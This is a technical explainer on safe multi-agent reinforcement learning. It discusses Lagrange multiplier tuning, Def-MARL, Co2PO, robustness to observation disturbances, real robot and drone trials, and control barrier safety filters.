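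| Near its starting value | Far from budget, above or below | The learning rate is too low, or the code resets the multiplier | Raise the rate, or keep the value between rounds |
| At its cap | Above budget | The cap is too low, or the budget is out of reach | Train on cost alone for a while |

In the last case, the team trains without reward, and the lowest cost it reaches roughly estimates the smallest achievable budget. If this estimate is well below the current budget, the cap was probably the problem.

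Multipliers often stay stuck near their starting value. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* notes that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code uses a multiplier learning rate of 0.0000001. That is 10,000 times smaller than the rate Gu and colleagues published.

*Co2PO* uses a budget of 25 and a discount factor of 0.96, and these settings show how a unit error could disable a multiplier. At that discount, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.96) = 25$. If the code compares the budget with the critic's discounted output, as Algorithm 3 does, even a team that is unsafe at every step stays within the budget.

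### Agents that stop moving

Agents that have stopped attempting the task have a cost near zero and earn about as much reward as agents that stand still. In the gate test with two robots carrying a load, MACPO's robots never collided but rarely reached the goal. Lei and colleagues explain that a large penalty or a complex environment can make robots wander locally instead of advancing, and detect this by dividing the distance covered towards the goal by the length of the path. The ratio was 0.95 for their own method, 0.74 for MACPO and 0.68 for an equal division of the budget.

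Sometimes only some of the agents fail to complete the task. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* tested this in a simulation where three agents must pass through a corridor and cover three goals. Teams trained with a weak penalty left one agent behind, while those trained with a strong penalty ignored the goals entirely. An engineer should therefore log each agent's progress as well as the team's reward.

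The usual cause is a penalty that becomes strong before the agents have learned to earn reward. The first check is whether the team can learn the task with no cost limit. If it can, training can start with a low multiplier or a loose budget and tighten the constraint gradually.

Another remedy is to reward exploration. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, 2025) describes E2C, a method that encourages agents to make varied observations, which they rarely do when standing still. E2C matched or outperformed common baselines on the tasks tested and reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50%. The exploration bonus changes what the agents optimise, so the engineer should exclude it when measuring their reward.

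### MACPO in endless recovery

An agent that is far over its cost limit needs many recovery steps. If its cost is 30 above the limit and each step lowers it by 1, about 30 recovery updates are normal. The run has failed if recovery continues while the measured cost stays flat.

If the cost fell at first and then levelled off above the budget, the budget may be too low to meet. If the cost never fell, another agent may control it, and the remedy is a shared-cost advantage over joint actions. Alternatively, the batch may be too small to show which actions affect the cost, and the remedy is more data. An agent may also alternate between recovery steps and reward steps that break the limit again. A smaller trust region helps with this, as does training on a budget slightly below the real one.

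Long recovery is harmful because the agent ignores reward and can lose skills it has already learned. To avoid it, the designer can begin with a budget equal to the present cost and lower it in stages. In the linear approximation, one update can reduce an agent's cost by at most

$$\sqrt{2\delta\, b^\top H^{-1} b},$$

where $b$ is the cost gradient, $H$ the Hessian of the KL divergence and $\delta$ the trust-region limit. If each reduction in the budget is smaller than this, the agent can meet the new limit without a recovery step and may still improve its reward.

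### Rare severe episodes

A team can meet its cost limit on average and still have a few episodes with very high costs. When this happens, the cost in the training log is mostly flat with occasional spikes, and the Lagrange multiplier jumps at each spike, then slowly falls.

Finding such failures takes many test episodes. Even if 300 episodes contain no severe event, the true rate could still be about 1%, since a 1% rate would produce that result roughly one time in 20.

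To reduce severe events, the designer can give them a separate cost with its own budget and multiplier, so that a crash at full speed no longer counts the same as light contact. Starting some training episodes just before a hazard gives the agents more examples to learn from, but those episodes should not count towards the measured cost, because they make hazards look more common than they are.

### Why a zero budget destabilises multipliers

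For collisions, the obvious budget is zero. But cost can't be negative, so the multiplier update becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta J_C, \qquad J_C \ge 0,$$

and the multiplier can never fall. With a budget of 4 bumps, batches with too many and too few bumps balance out. With a budget of zero, every stray crash raises the multiplier, and no number of safe episodes lowers it.

During training, agents choose actions partly at random, so some risk usually remains. If one episode in 100 still contains a crash with a cost of 1, the multiplier rises by $0.01\eta$ per update on average for as long as training continues. As the multiplier grows, it amplifies errors in the cost estimate. At a multiplier of 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the cost advantage changes the penalised advantage by 10. The agents' reward can then fall suddenly and sharply, or training can end with a poor policy.

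Dividing the penalised advantage by $1+\lambda$, as SafePO does, keeps the gradient from growing, but the weight on reward shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ grows. Capping the multiplier stops both effects, but once the multiplier reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty. A small positive budget lets the multiplier fall, but only slowly. A budget of zero is also a problem for MACPO, because a single crash in a batch puts the agent over budget.

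### Def-MARL: a target instead of a price

Zhang, So and colleagues designed Def-MARL for limits that allow no violations. It searches for the best performance target that the team can meet safely, instead of adding a penalty for cost to the objective.

Def-MARL minimises a task loss, which is the negative of the reward. (The paper calls this loss "cost".) Let $J_\ell(\pi)$ be the total loss and $h(\pi)$ the worst safety violation at any time, which is negative if the agents always keep a margin. The epigraph form of the problem adds a number $z$, the most loss allowed:

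$$\min_z\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi \max\big\{h(\pi),\ J_\ell(\pi)-z\big\} \le 0.$$

The inner problem finds the policy that comes closest to meeting both the safety limit and the target $z$. The outer problem finds the smallest $z$ for which a policy meets both. In an invented example, a team can choose from three routes:

| | Short route | Medium route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
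| Loss | 4 | 6 | 9 | |
| Worst violation | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | |
| Larger term at $z=3$ | 1 | 3 | 6 | Short, but not acceptable |
| Larger term at $z=5$ | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | Short, but not acceptable |
| Larger term at $z=6$ | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | Medium |
| Larger term at $z=10$ | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | Long |

The smallest acceptable target is 6, and with it the team takes the medium route, which is the best safe one. With a generous target such as 10, the team only has to improve its safety margin, so it takes the long route. Unlike a large multiplier, a large $z$ doesn't enlarge the gradient, because $z$ is only subtracted from the loss.

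#### Training and acting

In training, the policy network receives $z$ as an extra input, and the algorithm draws many starting values of $z$ at random. After each step, it subtracts that step's loss from $z$, so if the target is 6 and the first step has a loss of 1, the target for the rest of the episode is 5. Def-MARL updates the policies with PPO, using a central critic for the loss and a local critic for each agent's worst future violation.

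After training, each Def-MARL agent searches for the smallest $z$ at which its local critic predicts no violation. In theory, agents in contact should then exchange their $z$ values and all use the largest. The main tests left out this exchange, which made little difference in a separate comparison. Unlike MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, Def-MARL still needs a critic after training, so an error in that critic can directly cause an unsafe action.

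Agents can allow for such errors by requiring the predicted violation to be below $-\xi$ instead of 0. In a task where three agents form a line, raising $\xi$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of agents that stayed safe from 93.4% to 100%, but the loss also rose from 0.102 to 0.127.

#### Results in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on six tasks with small moving agents and two HalfCheetah tasks from Safe MAMuJoCo, with three seeds and 32 starting conditions. Def-MARL used the same settings on every task. It was about as safe as the most cautious baselines and had much lower loss than they did. The baselines with low loss often violated the safety constraints.

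The safety rate is the share of agents that stay safe for a whole episode. Def-MARL's rate was 97.9% to 99.0% on the six tasks with three agents. At 97.9%, between 2% and 6% of episodes contained a violation, depending on how often several agents were unsafe in the same episode. A policy trained with 8 agents had a rate of 99.5% when tested with 512 agents at the same density, which is an average of two or three unsafe agents per episode. Graphics memory limited training to 16 agents.

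The comparison between Def-MARL and MAPPO-Lagrangian is limited. Two of the three MAPPO-Lagrangian versions kept the official learning rate of 0.0000001, so they were in effect fixed penalties of 1 and 5. Only the third had a multiplier that moved noticeably, and it trained less smoothly than Def-MARL and did worst of all on the tasks with three moving agents. All three versions also had a budget of zero, the hardest case for a multiplier. Def-MARL is therefore a good candidate when no violation is acceptable, but the results don't show that it would outperform a well-tuned multiplier on a positive budget, such as a limit on average electricity use.

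### Co2PO: a warning before the violation

A multiplier responds to violations that have already occurred. *Co2PO*, from February 2026, adds a warning system. It works as follows:

1. Each agent has a hazard predictor, which learns from past data whether the agent will incur a cost above 0.1 within the next few steps.
2. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, the agent writes a message to a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of its state, a learned signal of what it intends to do, a signal for giving way and the hazard probability.
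3. Each agent reads up to three messages, from the agents whose states are most similar to its own, and uses them to choose its action.
4. The threshold adjusts so that agents write on about 5% of steps.

The agents still train with a multiplier, so Co2PO is itself a Lagrangian method. It also needs a working communication link after training.

The tests used seven tasks from SafePO, with a cost budget of 25, three seeds and 3 million steps. Four tasks have the speed limits described in the previous section. The table gives the reward of the best checkpoint whose average cost was within budget, and the average cost at the end of training.

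| Task | MAPPO-Lagrangian: reward | Co2PO: reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian: final cost | Co2PO: final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | 1,904 | 2,054 | 1.1 | 15.2 |
| HalfCheetah 6x1 | 1,778 | 1,894 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Ant 2x4 | 1,315 | 1,418 | 1.4 | 13.8 |
| Ant 4x2 | 1,374 | 1,468 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

Co2PO earned 6.5% to 7.9% more reward. Removing parts of the method reduced the gain:

| Version | HalfCheetah 2x3: reward | Ant 4x2: reward |
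|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2,054 | 1,468 |
| No blackboard | 1,907 | 1,365 |
| A message at every step | 1,915 | 1,284 |
| No training for the hazard predictor | 1,936 | 566 |

Without the blackboard, the reward was almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's, which is good evidence that communication caused the improvement. Without hazard training, the final cost on Ant rose to 28.2, which is over the budget.

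#### Are Lagrangian methods too conservative?

On the speed-limit tasks in the Co2PO paper, MAPPO-Lagrangian left more than 90% of its budget unused. The paper argues that the method converges to overly conservative policies, but the tests used one nearly fixed penalty that was too strong, so they don't show that multipliers in general make teams too cautious. MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at 0.78 with a learning rate of 0.00001. Under Algorithm 3's update, even a team with no cost would need 78,000 multiplier steps to bring it to zero. Co2PO's own multiplier started at 0.1 and had a learning rate 50 times higher.

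Co2PO's higher reward came with more violations. During training, its average cost peaked at 126 to 154 on these four tasks, compared with 3 or 4 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Between 29% and 45% of its evaluation episodes were over budget, while none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's were. These percentages probably cover the whole of training, since MAPPO was over budget in only 71% of episodes on HalfCheetah 2x3 despite a final cost of 667. Co2PO's violations would still rule out training on real machines in many settings, and the paper acknowledges that such peaks may be unacceptable.

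The other three tasks, in which separate ants walk to goals, should suit a warning system better, because the ants can get in each other's way. In the easiest version, no method incurred any cost, and HAPPO, which has no messages or cost limit, earned the most reward. In the two harder versions, every method exceeded the budget in every evaluation episode. In one of them, Co2PO's final cost was 79, compared with 56 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 47 for HAPPO. Co2PO is worth trying on a team that has a reliable communication link and meets its budget but earns too little reward, but there is no evidence yet that it can make a crowded team safe.

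### When observations are wrong

A team that stays within its cost limit in the simulator may exceed it when its sensors are slightly wrong. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and two other methods on simulated robots and road traffic, applying small, deliberately chosen disturbances to the observations of some agents. Costs rose substantially, while the reward often stayed at its normal level or even increased.

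A low cost in ordinary tests is therefore evidence only about the conditions tested. Adding random noise is a useful but insufficient check. On a robot-hand task, random noise left MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost at zero, while deliberately chosen disturbances of the same size raised it. Reward is also a poor indicator of failure, so operators should monitor cost separately and compare it with the critic's prediction.

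The paper's upper bound on the added cost grows in proportion to the size of the disturbance but with the square of the number of agents affected. This is a reason to test faults that could affect many robots at once, such as a wrong map or a delay in a shared network. Training with disturbed observations may make teams more robust, though most of the evidence comes from single agents.

### Trials on real robots

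Real trials add delays, imperfect motors and contacts that a simulator doesn't reproduce exactly. In *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization in Real Robot Control*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the move from simulation to real robots with a framework that can be added to existing multi-agent algorithms and needs no manual tuning of safety bounds. From experiments in simulation and on real robots, they report a better balance between reward and safety than several strong baselines achieved. This doesn't guarantee that a team meets a particular limit, so anyone who uses the framework should still count violations on their own robots.

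Besides the gate, Lei and colleagues tested their two four-legged robots in a bent corridor 1.3 m wide and in an area with scattered obstacles. A motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions, so the trials didn't test navigation with on-board sensors. The trials show that the learned behaviour can work on real machines, but not how often it fails.

The drone trials of Def-MARL do include success rates. Three small drones had to fly through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals, from 16 starting positions. The comparison was with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the drones' motion:

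| Method | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% |
| Central planner | 0% |
| Central planner, with a goal assigned to each drone | 87.5% |
| Separate planners, with assigned goals | 62.5% |

Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine flights with seven drones. In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view. With Def-MARL, they lost sight of it for 86 time steps on average, compared with 206 with the central planner and 251 with separate planners.

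These results are encouraging, but none of the drone trials included MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian. Sixteen successes are also too few to establish high reliability, because a method that fails 17% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 16 times in a row.

### When the team also needs a safety filter

A limit on average cost isn't enough if a single violation could injure someone or destroy a machine, or if the robots learn on real hardware. The team then also needs a runtime safety filter, which checks each action before the robot carries it out and changes it if necessary. A filter is usually unnecessary for a limit on average delay or energy use.

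Many filters use a control barrier function $B$, which is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of safety. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,B(s_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a safety margin of 1 m, the margin may shrink to 0.8 m at the next step and 0.64 m at the one after. The designer has to include braking distance in $B$. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop, so a 1 m gap to a wall leaves no margin.

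Filters for teams also have to divide the margin between robots. If two robots approach each other and each filter lets its robot use the full 0.2 m, the margin falls to 0.6 m. Each filter can instead allow its robot half of the 0.2 m, or a central filter can choose both actions together. The filter needs accurate positions, a model of how actions change the state, and enough computing time in every control cycle. It also needs a fallback for states in which no action meets the condition.

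*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) uses a filter with a linear model of the next step and soft constraints, so it can return an action even when it can't meet every limit. The filter greatly reduced violations during training when the agents faced outside disturbances or started in unsafe states. But it still needs a central computer after training, and soft constraints don't guarantee safety. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, by Deng, Li and colleagues, goes further and lists both shielding and constrained optimisation among the approaches that provide only soft guarantees. A filter can guarantee more than that, but only while its model is accurate.

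Filters can also make a team worse at its task. Two robots that both stop to avoid a collision may block each other indefinitely. *Enhancing Safety and Performance in Multi-agent Systems and Soft Robots* (Choudhary, 2025) proposes to reduce this loss by letting an agent use information about its neighbours' safety models. The engineer should test the policy and filter together and log how often the filter changes an action. If changes are frequent, the robots are no longer following the policy the team learned, and more training with the filter in place is the better remedy.
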